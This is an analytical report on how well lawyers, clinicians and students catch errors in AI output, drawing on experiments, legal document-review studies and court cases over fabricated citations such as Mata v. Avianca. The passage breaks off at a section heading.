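When a quarter of the citations are invented, a failed search should alarm the reviewer. At the lowest rate of invention, about 499 in 500 failed searches come from gaps in the database. A reviewer who has spent hours chasing such gaps will probably start to assume that the next failed search is another one. That assumption is almost always right, but it leads the reviewer to accept the rare invented citation.

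A more accurate tool can therefore lower the share of errors that reviewers catch. Suppose a tool gets 10% of items wrong and the reviewer catches 90% of the errors, which leaves one error in every 100 items. A new tool gets only 2% wrong, but the reviewer has come to trust it and catches just 40% of the errors. That leaves 1.2 errors in every 100 items, slightly more than before.

This effect has a limit. A reviewer who misses 10% of errors can get at most ten times worse, by missing all of them. If the new tool makes less than a tenth as many errors as the old one, fewer get through even if nobody checks. In measurements of ChatGPT, about 25% of the citations from GPT-3.5 were false, so a reviewer who caught 90% of them would leave 2.5 false citations in every 100. At GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57%, the reviewer must catch at least 62% to do as well. At a rate of one invented citation in 4,940,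 the reviewer need not catch any. But a lawyer who stops checking because invented cases have become rare may also stop noticing misstated rulings, which have probably not declined as fast.

Reviewers may catch a smaller share of AI errors when errors are rare, but the size of this effect is uncertain. Bauer (2026) asserts in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that people's ability to oversee an AI system "decays precisely when the system is good", but the paper is a mathematical model of legal liability and does not measure this. In the experiments, researchers planted errors at high rates. The AI was wrong in a quarter of its answers in both of Recchia's experiments, on 30% of the later mammograms, and in half of its answers to the Pakistani doctors who received flawed advice. If rarity does lower detection, reviewers using a good tool in daily work would catch a smaller share of its errors than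 these experiments suggest.

The AI was wrong on only about 9% of the knee scans, yet the clinicians correctly diagnosed about two-thirds of those scans, a better result than the radiologists or Recchia's online participants achieved. This comparison does not settle how the error rate affects reviewers, because the clinicians were doing a different task and the screen showed them how confident the AI was. A proper test would give the same reviewers the same task and vary only the error rate.

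Attention also tends to fall the longer a person watches for something that seldom happens. A reviewer may check the fortieth citation in a brief more quickly than the first, particularly if the previous 39 were sound. None of these experiments tracked detection over a long working day, but clinicians in the knee-scan experiment averaged 14.0 seconds per scan without AI and 9.4 seconds with it. Those who did not specialise in sports medicine went from 16.1 seconds to 8.9. They were more accurate overall with AI, so the quicker reading was often justified, but it left less time to notice when the AI was wrong.

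### Expertise, training, warnings and responsibility

Expertise reduces over-reliance but does not remove it. In the skin experiment, Columbia DBMI reports that wrong AI answers with explanations lowered laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Orson Xu, who led the study, says that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence. A lawyer who knows a field well may similarly notice that a described ruling is odd, but most lawyers sometimes work outside their specialty. In Recchia's second experiment, participants with legal experience did not do significantly better overall, but the questions covered surgery and Lojban as well as law.

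The evidence on training is weaker. Twenty hours of training did not fully protect the Pakistani doctors, but the trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped. People may also underestimate their own tendency to accept wrong AI output. All 20 clinicians interviewed after the knee-scan experiment denied that the AI had misled them.

General warnings seem to do little. The knee-scan clinicians had seen examples of wrong AI diagnoses and knew that low-confidence ones were unreliable, but those diagnoses still misled them most often. A warning about a particular answer may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested this with 72 AI-trained physicians, who again had six cases and three planted errors. Half saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, and also saw each recommendation with a rating and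 traffic-light colour based on the judgments of three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations. The trial tested the benchmark accuracy and the ratings together, so it does not show which one helped.

Explanations of the AI's output are a less reliable protection. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points, and by about nine when the predictions came with an explanation. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who received a misleading answer often failed to improve their diagnosis or made it worse, and seeing the model's reasoning did not help. They tended to rate the misleading answers as neutral or poor, so some of them apparently distrusted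 the advice but could not find the right diagnosis themselves.

BrainFacts describes a hiring experiment in which reminding users that the final decision was theirs did not reduce automation bias, but showing them separate ratings instead of a single score did. Financial incentives have not clearly helped either. Some participants in Recchia's first experiment knew they could earn £6 if their way of questioning the model proved useful for improving AI, and they did no better than the rest. In the second experiment, 39 of the freelancers could earn $15 for each correct answer, but they still became more confident in wrong AI answers after their research.

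These incentives are small compared with the prospect of losing a licence, so they do not show that professional sanctions have no effect. But a sanction can only make a lawyer try harder, and the freelancers were already spending 20 minutes on each question. *Check the box!* (2023), an experiment on AI-based selection of job applicants, found that decision quality depended on how intensively people verified the AI's output. Accountability is most likely to help a reviewer who is not checking at all.

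### Biased advice in hiring and lending

Some faults can't be seen in any single decision. Researchers at the University of Washington asked people to choose three of five job candidates to interview, in four rounds. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* explains that four of the five candidates were equally qualified, and that names and affiliations signalled their race. Participants had no AI advice in the first round, and later received neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations, which the researchers wrote themselves to control the bias. *The Overreliance Trap*, an analysis by the AI company OwnYourAI, gives the sample as 528 people.

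HRD's *Is your AI hiring system making you racist?* quotes the researchers as saying that participants "mirrored the AI". Because the candidates were equally qualified, following the recommendation did not look like a mistake in any one round. A reviewer would have had to compare many decisions to see that the tool consistently favoured one race. The same problem could arise in law if a tool that ranks possible clients or settlement offers slightly favours one group.

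Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) ran a larger experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each professional chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals' pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed.

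About a third of the professionals had no AI advice, a third saw grades from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from an AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and that relying on the discriminatory one might lead them to discriminate. Participants were still just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Without AI, the professionals had favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory AI they favoured men. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

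But the professionals did not follow either AI closely. Even when one applicant had a much higher grade than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, not far from chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Slight deference was still enough to reverse the overall preference between men and women. In interviews afterwards, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness.

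### When reviewers reject correct advice

People sometimes rely too much on AI, but they also reject advice that is right. Medical Economics reports that roughly three-quarters of studies on algorithm aversion have found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. When AI alone was more accurate than people, adding a person to check its work made the results worse. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that found the same pattern, but also found that where people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone.

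In the questions with GPT-3.5, people both accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones. They gave a wrong answer to nearly a fifth of the questions on which the model's direct answer was right. Since the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, they lost almost as many points this way as by accepting its errors. Telling reviewers only to be suspicious could make such results worse. A lawyer who wrongly rejects a sound citation usually wastes only the time it takes to look it up again, but one who rejects a correct warning that a deadline has changed could lose the case.

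Reviewers sometimes catch most of the errors. *Black Box Warning* mentions a study of automated heart readings in which clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, which implies that they corrected the rest. On the knee scans, the AI alone was right about 91% of the time and the clinicians alone 87.2%, but together they reached 96.4%. The clinicians rejected about two-thirds of the AI's wrong diagnoses and accepted nearly all of its right ones.

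Knowledge probably explains the difference between these clinicians and Recchia's participants. Without help, the clinicians correctly read about 77% of the scans that the AI got wrong. The online participants did barely better than chance on their own, so they had little knowledge to correct the model with. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment on people working with language models, which had more encouraging results. They concluded that its participants had probably succeeded because they had some knowledge that the model lacked. The researchers expect this advantage to shrink as models improve.

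### How far the findings apply to legal work

A lawyer checking whether a case exists can search a database and usually get a definite answer, while a radiologist has only the image to judge. Automation bias does its harm when the lawyer decides whether a search is worth the effort, and should do little once the lawyer runs it. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, nobody at the firm ran a search before filing.

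Medical results are a better guide to the harder parts of legal review, such as checking whether a brief describes a ruling fairly or has missed a precedent, which require judgment and take longer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, notes that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify. If lawyers behave the same way, they will defer most when checking for misstated rulings and omissions, which are already the hardest errors to catch.

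The figures from these experiments do not transfer directly to legal and professional work. Most of the experiments used invented advice or models that are now old, and nobody's health or job depended on the answers. Recchia's questions on contract and evidence law are the closest to legal work, but most of the people answering them were not lawyers, and choosing between two answers is much simpler than reviewing a 30-page brief. The direction of the effects is more likely to hold than their size, since wrong advice led people towards wrong answers in several professions and countries.

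These experiments also had no opposing lawyer. In litigation, that lawyer may be just as prone to confirmation bias but will be looking for mistakes. That scrutiny does not help with a contract, a letter of advice or an internal memo, which an opponent may never see.

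## How accurate legal reviewers are with and without AI help

Lawyers missed a good deal before AI arrived, so a fair judgment of how they review AI work needs a baseline. The oldest measurements come from document review, and they usually consist of two figures:

recall = relevant documents found ÷ all relevant documents in the collection

precision = relevant documents found ÷ all documents marked relevant

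Recall is the detection rate under another name. Low precision means that the reviewer raises many false alarms.

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, studied lawyers and paralegals searching about 40,000 documents to defend a large lawsuit. The team revised each keyword search until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found about 20%. One reason was that people involved in the accident at the centre of the case had called it an "unfortunate situation" in their writing. Precision was 79%, meaning most of the retrieved documents were relevant, but the team couldn't tell from them how much was missing.

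Reading every document did not make legal review consistent. Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010), in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, had two new teams re-read 5,000 documents that lawyers had already reviewed for a government inquiry into a telecoms merger. Each team marked as irrelevant about half of the documents that the first reviewers had marked as relevant. Overall agreement with the first review was 76% for one team and 72% for the other. These figures are weaker than they look because the first reviewers marked only about a tenth of the documents as relevant, so a person who marked everything irrelevant would have agreed with them about 90% of the time. Two computer systems agreed with the first review about 83% of the time, which is also below that 90%.

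Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack (2011), writing in the *Richmond Journal of Law and Technology*, had a better standard of comparison because senior lawyers had ruled on many of the disputed documents. People who read the whole collection found 59% of the relevant documents on average, and 32% of the documents they selected were relevant. People who used software to pick out likely documents found 77%, and 85% of their selections were relevant, though they read only about 2% of the collection. Grossman and Cormack chose two of the strongest software teams in a public evaluation, so an average team would probably have done less well. The manual result, in which reviewers missed about two in five relevant documents, is the more useful baseline here.

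### Four minutes a case

A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant does not respond. In debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, only 6% of defendants respond, so in most cases no opposing party checks the plaintiff's filing for faults. The court's staff lawyers review as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in these cases each year. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the lawyers spend about four minutes on each request, checking more than a dozen legal requirements in a file that averages 55 pages.

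The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to a debt buyer, a company that buys unpaid debts and sues to collect them. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a claim filed after the four-year time limit or missing evidence of who owned the debt. In 10%, the court should have awarded less because the plaintiff had asked for more in the final request than in the original complaint. In 32%, it should have made the plaintiff amend the papers before granting judgment. If 4% is typical, the court wrongly grants about 1,200 such judgments a year.

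An audit of only granted cases cannot give a detection rate, because it leaves out the cases the court rejected. But about half of this sample came from requests for judgment, whatever their outcome. The court rejected none of these requests over the requirements in the audit, although six had a defect that should have prevented judgment. Six defects is a very small number, and a court that normally caught a third of them would still miss all six about 9% of the time.

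The audit is only as good as its own reviewers, who were law students working from guidelines that the researchers had written with judges and court staff. Three students checked each case independently, taking 14.1 minutes on average, and the majority decided. The researchers measured how far the students agreed with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

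A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For one requirement, evidence of the balance when the original lender wrote off the debt, the students agreed 92% of the time but kappa was only 0.50. Nearly all files passed, so two students marking at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 84% of the time. The highest kappa for any requirement was 0.77. Taking a majority of three makes the results more reliable, but careful readers would probably still disagree about some of the defects.

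### The same review with an AI assistant

Worledge and colleagues then built an assistant to help with these reviews, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each requirement, it searches the file, extracts relevant quotations and tables, and discards any it cannot find in the original. It then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation and links to the cited pages.

To test it, the researchers recruited 66 law students and gave them 80 minutes of training, designed with a court lawyer who specialises in default judgments. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. The researchers compared students who saw the assistant's recommendations with students who had only the file and the same list of requirements.

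Students with the assistant judged about 94% of requirements correctly, and those without it about 88%, a difference of 5.3 percentage points. Students with the assistant were also 25.9% faster, taking about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49. At seven requirements per case, that is a little over four minutes instead of almost six. They saved the most time when they would otherwise have had to search many pages for one fact.

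Average accuracy reveals little about how many defects the students caught, because most files met most requirements. A student who marked everything "satisfied" would also have scored well. The researchers report recall separately for each requirement, and their rates work out as follows:

| Requirement | Reviews with a defect | Caught without AI | Caught with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date, and claim within the time limit | 32 | 29 (91%) | 31 (97%) |
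| Debtor's last known address | 19 | 13 (68%) | 12 (63%) |
| Sum requested matches the complaint | 18 | 11 (61%) | 17 (94%) |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 11 (79%) | 12 (86%) |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 3 (50%) | 3 (50%) |
| All five | 89 | 67 (75%) | 75 (84%) |

Six of the eight extra defects that students caught with AI involved one requirement, that the sum requested match the complaint. Worledge and colleagues say that difference amounts to only one or two cases, which would fit if several students had reviewed the same files. On four other requirements combined, students caught 56 of 71 defects without AI and 58 with it. The remaining two requirements, a sworn declaration and proof that the defendant had agreed to the debt, had no defects.

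Most of the gain in accuracy came from fewer false alarms. Based on the precision figures for the five requirements in the table, students wrongly marked a requirement as unmet about 128 times without the assistant and about 70 times with it. Missed defects fell from 22 to 14. Fewer false alarms save the court time and spare creditors needless amendments, but they do not help a debtor facing a claim that the court should reject.

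In the same study, the assistant alone was right on about 93% of requirements. The students' review added about one percentage point, a difference that was not statistically significant. The assistant made about 104 wrong recommendations, and the students who used it finished with about 90 wrong decisions. The researchers report that the students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. If so, the students must also have overruled around 40 correct recommendations.

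Students also accepted some wrong recommendations. Worledge and colleagues counted this as over-reliance only if an unaided student had judged the same point correctly. By that measure, over-reliance affected a few reviews under most requirements. The measure excludes points that students in both groups misjudged, so students probably accepted more wrong recommendations than it includes.

Even without AI, the students did much better than the court on the most serious defects. They caught eight of 11 without the assistant and nine of 11 with it, while the court had caught none of six. The students were new to the task, but they had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. They were also quick to reject, which raises recall but also causes more false alarms. The comparison is rough because there were so few serious defects, but it suggests that a checklist and a few more minutes per case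 could help the court at least as much as the assistant.

The experiment lasted four hours, including training, so the students had no time to get used to the assistant. The results therefore do not show how closely they would check its recommendations after several months of use.

### Memos written and revised with AI

Legal writing leaves much more to the writer's judgment than reviewing a default judgment, which means checking a fixed file against fixed requirements. Four professors at the University of Minnesota, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz, ran a randomised trial to test whether using AI early in a project weakens a person's later reasoning without it. They published the results in April 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*.

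About 100 second- and third-year law students completed four tasks, which Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* sets out in detail:

1. They had up to 75 minutes to read five legal sources on an unfamiliar subject and write a memo explaining the rule. One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other worked without AI.
2. They answered six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, without AI or the sources.
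3. They had up to 60 minutes to write a second memo applying the rule to a client's situation. Nobody could use AI, but everyone could consult their own first memo.
4. They had 20 minutes to revise the second memo, and both groups used Gemini.

AI improved the first memo by 50% to 70%, according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*. The Indian law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas reports that the average student without AI ranked at the 25th percentile for quality, and the average student with AI at the 71st. Both groups averaged just under 3.9 correct answers out of six on the closed-book questions, although the professors had predicted that the AI group would understand the law less well afterward.

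The AI group also wrote better second memos, even though nobody had AI for that task. Schwarcz told Law360 in *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* that AI had helped the students understand the legal framework better. A simpler possibility is that those students had a better first memo in front of them, since their advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for its quality. The groups' equal scores on the closed-book questions also suggest that they remembered and understood the law about equally well. The trial may therefore show that a good AI-assisted memo remains useful for later work done without AI, which matters in practice but is different from improving a lawyer's own reasoning.

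One reader objected that 75 minutes was too short for the group without AI to absorb the sources. A member of the research team replied on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) that the sources filled only 12 pages, that the researchers had tested the time limit beforehand, and that this group used about 69 of the 75 minutes on average. The team member also said that the trial had not compared AI-assisted review with cursory human review.

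The last task came closest to human review, because students had to decide which of Gemini's changes to keep. Weak memos improved and strong ones tended to get worse. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas reports that the lowest-scoring memos gained almost two points and the highest-scoring ones lost as many as eight. Students who had written careful analyses apparently accepted smoother versions that left out some of the analysis. The students had been working for nearly three hours by then, and Schwarcz told Law360 that tiredness and time pressure may have affected the results.

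Some of this pattern would appear without any AI. An exceptionally high score usually reflects some luck in the marking, so a second score tends to be closer to the average. The lowest scores tend to rise for the same reason. Everyone used Gemini for the revision, so without a group revising by hand in the same 20 minutes, the trial cannot separate the effect of the AI from hurry, tiredness or chance. A lawyer using AI to finish a brief late at night faces the same hurry and tiredness, but the size of the losses is a poor guide to how AI revision affects good work in calmer conditions.

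### Quality scores and detection rates

An earlier trial by Schwarcz and a partly different team looked directly at hallucinations. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) examined whether newer tools could improve legal work without adding false content. According to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*, 127 students at Minnesota and Michigan took part. They completed legal tasks with Vincent AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with no AI. Vincent AI searches a legal database before it answers, while o1-preview works through a problem in steps but had no such database.

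o1-preview and Vincent AI both improved the quality of the work and made the students more productive in five of the six tasks. This was a clear advance on GPT-4, which had made law students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024). An earlier version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reported that work done with o1-preview contained some hallucinations, whereas students using Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as students without AI.

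It is tempting to conclude that students checked Vincent AI's output well and o1-preview's badly. But the count covers only the work that students handed in, and that depends on several things at once:

errors in the final work = errors in the AI draft × (1 − detection rate) + errors the person adds

The number of false statements in finished work doesn't show how well a student caught errors. A student who removes 18 of 20 false statements from a draft hands in work with two, and so does a student who receives a draft with two and removes neither. Vincent AI may have given its users fewer false statements to catch. Both tools also date from 2024, so the counts are weak evidence about current models.

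An overall quality score is an even poorer measure of how many errors reviewers catch. Markers reward structure, clarity and depth, and an AI draft can gain more on those than it loses for citing one invented case. A judge may sanction the lawyer for that citation even if the rest of the brief is excellent. To measure detection, researchers must know which errors were in the draft before review. They can plant errors, as in the medical trials with flawed ChatGPT advice, or compare every AI recommendation with an agreed answer, as Worledge and colleagues did.

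How a tool presents its output can also change speed without a visible change in quality. Worledge and colleagues describe an experiment in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints with AI summaries or highlighting. Highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone saved no time. A quality score cannot show whether the students missed the same things as before or different things that balanced out.

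### Practising lawyers and judges

Most of these trials used law students, who are cheaper to recruit and easier to bring together than lawyers. Few trials used practising lawyers, and some of those were very small. In one cited by Worledge and colleagues, four software lawyers checked dataset licences with an AI tool. The trial found large time savings but did not measure accuracy.

In a much larger trial, *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms for three months and randomly assigned some of them to use an AI drafting assistant. Other patent lawyers marked the work without knowing who had used the assistant. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, reports that drafts written with AI scored 0.34 standard deviations higher after ten days and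 0.38 higher after 90 days. A gain of 0.38 would move the median lawyer to about the 65th percentile.

The trial also tested review on day 90, when every lawyer had to mark corrections on (redline) a patent document without AI. The Korean summary *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026) reports that senior lawyers who had been using the assistant scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than senior lawyers who had not. Lawyers with less than seven years' experience gained nothing on average, although the assistant had improved their drafts more than it had improved senior lawyers' drafts. Some junior lawyers did better than before and others did worse.

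If that result holds, firms could misjudge which junior lawyers are ready to check AI work, because good AI-assisted drafts would hide weak reviewing skills. But only 24 junior lawyers took the redlining test, and just seven had worked without AI, so a few unusual scores among those seven could have changed the result. About a third of the 133 lawyers also dropped out before the end, and Google paid for the trial and supplied the tool. The redlining scores compare lawyers with each other and do not show the share of faults each one caught.

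Judges are even harder to study. The December 2025 survey of federal judges covered whether they used AI tools, but not how well they checked them. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes law professor Eric Posner's work comparing the decisions of AI models with those of human judges. The models applied the governing rules without mistakes, but the work does not measure how often a judge would notice a model's error.

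Posner's comparison also suggests caution about using students in place of judges. He notes that law students, like AI models, tend to apply rules rigidly, whereas experienced judges also draw on judgment and context. This difference probably matters little for checking whether a debt claim is within a four-year limit, but it could matter a great deal for deciding whether a brief describes a precedent fairly. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the Los Angeles court, which would test their assistant with people who do this work every day.

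## Fabricated citations that passed review

Experiments can measure how many errors a reviewer catches, but few have followed practising lawyers at work on real cases. Court decisions provide some of the missing evidence. When a judge rules on an invented citation, the decision often records who handled the document and what each person checked.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, has collected these decisions in a public database since April 2025. The database had 149 cases in early June 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), and 912 the following January. By spring 2026 it had more than 1,400, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts the total at 2,334 in late November 2026, slightly more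 than the 2,293 that Williams reported.

The total can only rise, so the number of new cases per quarter is a better guide to the trend. It fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. A little over halfway through the fourth quarter, it was 117. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools, which fits the lower hallucination rates of recent models. The number of cases fell even though AI drafting was spreading. Williams cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which text flagged by detection software as AI-generated rose from roughly 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. The latest quarterly counts will probably rise, though, because a ruling can come months after the faulty filing and Charlotin may not find it immediately.

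Charlotin's database includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which the court did not confirm that anyone had used AI. Courts seldom establish which tool a party used. The January 2026 version lists the AI tool as "Implied" for 44 of the 50 most recent decisions and names a tool for three.

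### Who files them

In October 2025, Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* analysed the 114 US cases in the database that involved lawyers or paralegals. Those cases covered 129 law firms and government offices. About half were solo practitioners, and another 40% were firms of two to 25 lawyers. The faulty filing came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of cases and the defendant's in 31%. The rest were matters such as bankruptcies that did not fit either label. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, Westlaw's tools in six and Anthropic's Claude in five.

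Pfefferkorn describes the American legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so they would account for many of the cases even if all lawyers checked equally carefully. But lawyers who practise alone have no colleague to read their drafts, and she notes that they often have little support and heavy caseloads. The plaintiffs' larger share is hard to interpret, because plaintiffs' lawyers may make more of these errors or defendants' lawyers may be better at finding them.

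Large firms have had failures too. City AM's *Top City law firm slammed for ‘misleading’ AI letters sent to court* reports that Sullivan & Cromwell, an elite American firm, apologised in April 2026 for AI hallucinations in a bankruptcy case. Letts's *AI will hallucinate* says the firm had AI policies, training and oversight.

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most cases in the database involve people without lawyers. Pfefferkorn's download contained 160 such cases from the United States, which she left out of her analysis. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally classes 64 of its 100 entries as involving litigants without lawyers and 18 as involving lawyers. It includes suspected and disputed cases, and Lee warns that the figures do not show which group makes more errors. When people represent themselves,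 usually no professional has checked the filing, so these cases mostly show how well opponents and courts review filings.

One careless lawyer can account for several entries. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers with at least two cases each, including a family lawyer with four within 30 days. Scientific American describes an Alabama lawyer who promised not to repeat the mistake, then cited more nonexistent cases in the next sentence.

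### A search that found nothing

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) made the problem widely known. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee during a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz, who had always practised in state courts, used ChatGPT to research the response. He was not admitted to practise in the federal court hearing the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the response.

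In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel found that LoDuca had read the document for style and grammar but had not looked at any of the cases it cited. LoDuca trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, and did not ask how he had done the research. Cranford made much the same mistake two years later in *Johnson v. Dunn*.

Schwartz did search for one of the cases, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", and could not find it. The judge was unsure whether this happened before the first filing or a later one, but either way Schwartz kept relying on the case. He told the court that he thought it might be unpublished or hard to access, and never considered that ChatGPT could have made it up. Searching for the case was the right check, but a failed search does not alert a reviewer who believes that invented cases are impossible.

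Two weeks after the filing, Avianca's lawyers submitted a brief listing seven decisions they could not locate. LoDuca forwarded it to Schwartz without reading it, and Schwartz did not tell him what was in it. The judge could not find several of the cases either and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Schwartz prepared an affidavit with excerpts of the fake opinions, and LoDuca looked it over and signed it. LoDuca noticed that the opinions were incomplete but assumed they were the best Schwartz could find.

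By then, reading the excerpts would have been enough to raise suspicion. The fake "Varghese" opinion began with Susan Varghese suing over the death of George Varghese, then described an airline turning Anish Varghese away from an overbooked flight. The judge called its legal analysis "gibberish". Even the lawyers hired to defend Schwartz and his firm accidentally listed three of the fake cases as authorities in their own brief, though they caught and corrected the mistake themselves.

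### A firm's policy and four signatures

By 2026, few lawyers could credibly say they had never heard of invented cases. In June of that year, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi issued a sanctions order in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*. Both sides had cited nonexistent cases in a dispute over legal fees, with four in the city's briefs and two in the plaintiff's.

Kathryn Williams, a partner in a Texas law firm, had drafted the city's briefs. Her firm required its lawyers to independently verify anything its AI research software produced, and most of the professional courses she attended in 2025 had covered AI, but she did not verify the citations. She told the court that the software covered the states where her firm usually practised, which did not include Mississippi, and then contradicted herself when the judge expressed concern. The firm's rule relied on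 the person who drafted the brief to check it.

The plaintiff's lead lawyer, Kathleen Wilson, practised alone and had no AI policy. She said she had not known AI could invent cases, but the judge did not believe her. Two months after apologising at the hearing, she filed documents in a bankruptcy court that contained nonexistent cases and statutes.

Both women were from out of state, so the court required each to work with a Mississippi lawyer who shared responsibility for the case. The briefs therefore had four signatures, but neither local lawyer had checked the citations. Shauncey Ridgeway, the plaintiff's local lawyer, had discussed the substance of the drafts with Wilson. Mark McClinton, the city's local lawyer, did not know that the briefs were being filed. He had let Williams add his signature to earlier documents that he had not read, and she added it to these briefs too.

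Neither side appears to have warned the other, since all four lawyers learned of the fakes in their own filings from the court's order. The judge found all six fakes while reading the briefs. In *Mata*, by contrast, an opponent who checked the citations exposed the fakes within two weeks.

### Reminders from the tool

An AI tool can display a warning at the moment a lawyer needs it, which a firm's policy cannot do, but the lawyer still has to act on it. In *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (Mullen, 2026), two insolvency practitioners asked the High Court in London for a block transfer, an order that moves a group of insolvency cases from one practitioner to another. Judges almost always decide such applications without a hearing. The respondent did not appear and had no lawyer, so the judge was probably the only independent reader of the letters from the applicants' law firm, Pinsent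 Masons.

A junior lawyer at the firm had used AI to research the application. UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI "hallucinations" in legal research* (2026) explains that the tool generated false text for Rule 12.37(5) of the insolvency rules. Clarkslegal's *Litigation and Artificial Intelligence* adds that the firm was still piloting the tool. The error was easy to check because the real rules are free to read on the British government's legislation website.

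The tool repeatedly warned the junior lawyer to verify the material against authoritative sources, according to Legal Cheek. AI Directory reports that one message described the tool as "not fully confident" of the exact wording. In experiments, warnings about a particular answer seem to work better than general ones, but this warning did not lead to a check. It appeared in the junior lawyer's conversation with the tool, so a supervisor who saw only the finished letter would have missed it. *Judge lambasts two-time artificial intelligence misuse by global firm Pinsent Masons* (So, 2026) reports that the judge criticised a partner and another solicitor for not checking the junior's work.

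The judge suspected that the quoted rule was an AI hallucination. In a second letter, the firm tried to explain the mistake, but he found the explanation "impossible to accept". That letter had also been prepared with AI, so the firm had failed to review its work properly even after the court had questioned it.

### A specialist legal tool

In the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer's review missed errors in briefs that cited real cases. Steven Howe was the court-appointed lawyer for John Farris, who was appealing a drug-trafficking sentence. Reed Smith's *What happens when artificial intelligence meets legal briefs* explains that Howe had a staff member upload court documents to Westlaw's CoCounsel and generate first drafts of the briefs. Howe did not check the drafts well enough to catch the false quotations and misstated rulings.

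According to EDRM's *“Hallucinations” by West’s CoCounsel?*, Howe said he had not used CoCounsel this way for an appeal before and was otherwise unfamiliar with it. He may have expected a tool from an established legal publisher to be reliable, but his inexperience with it was also a reason to check its output more.

The judges' first clue was the principal brief's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results", according to their explanation quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Tell Was the File Name of the Principal Brief* (2026). They might have noticed the false quotations without it, but a lawyer can remove this clue by renaming the file.

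### Failures inside the courts

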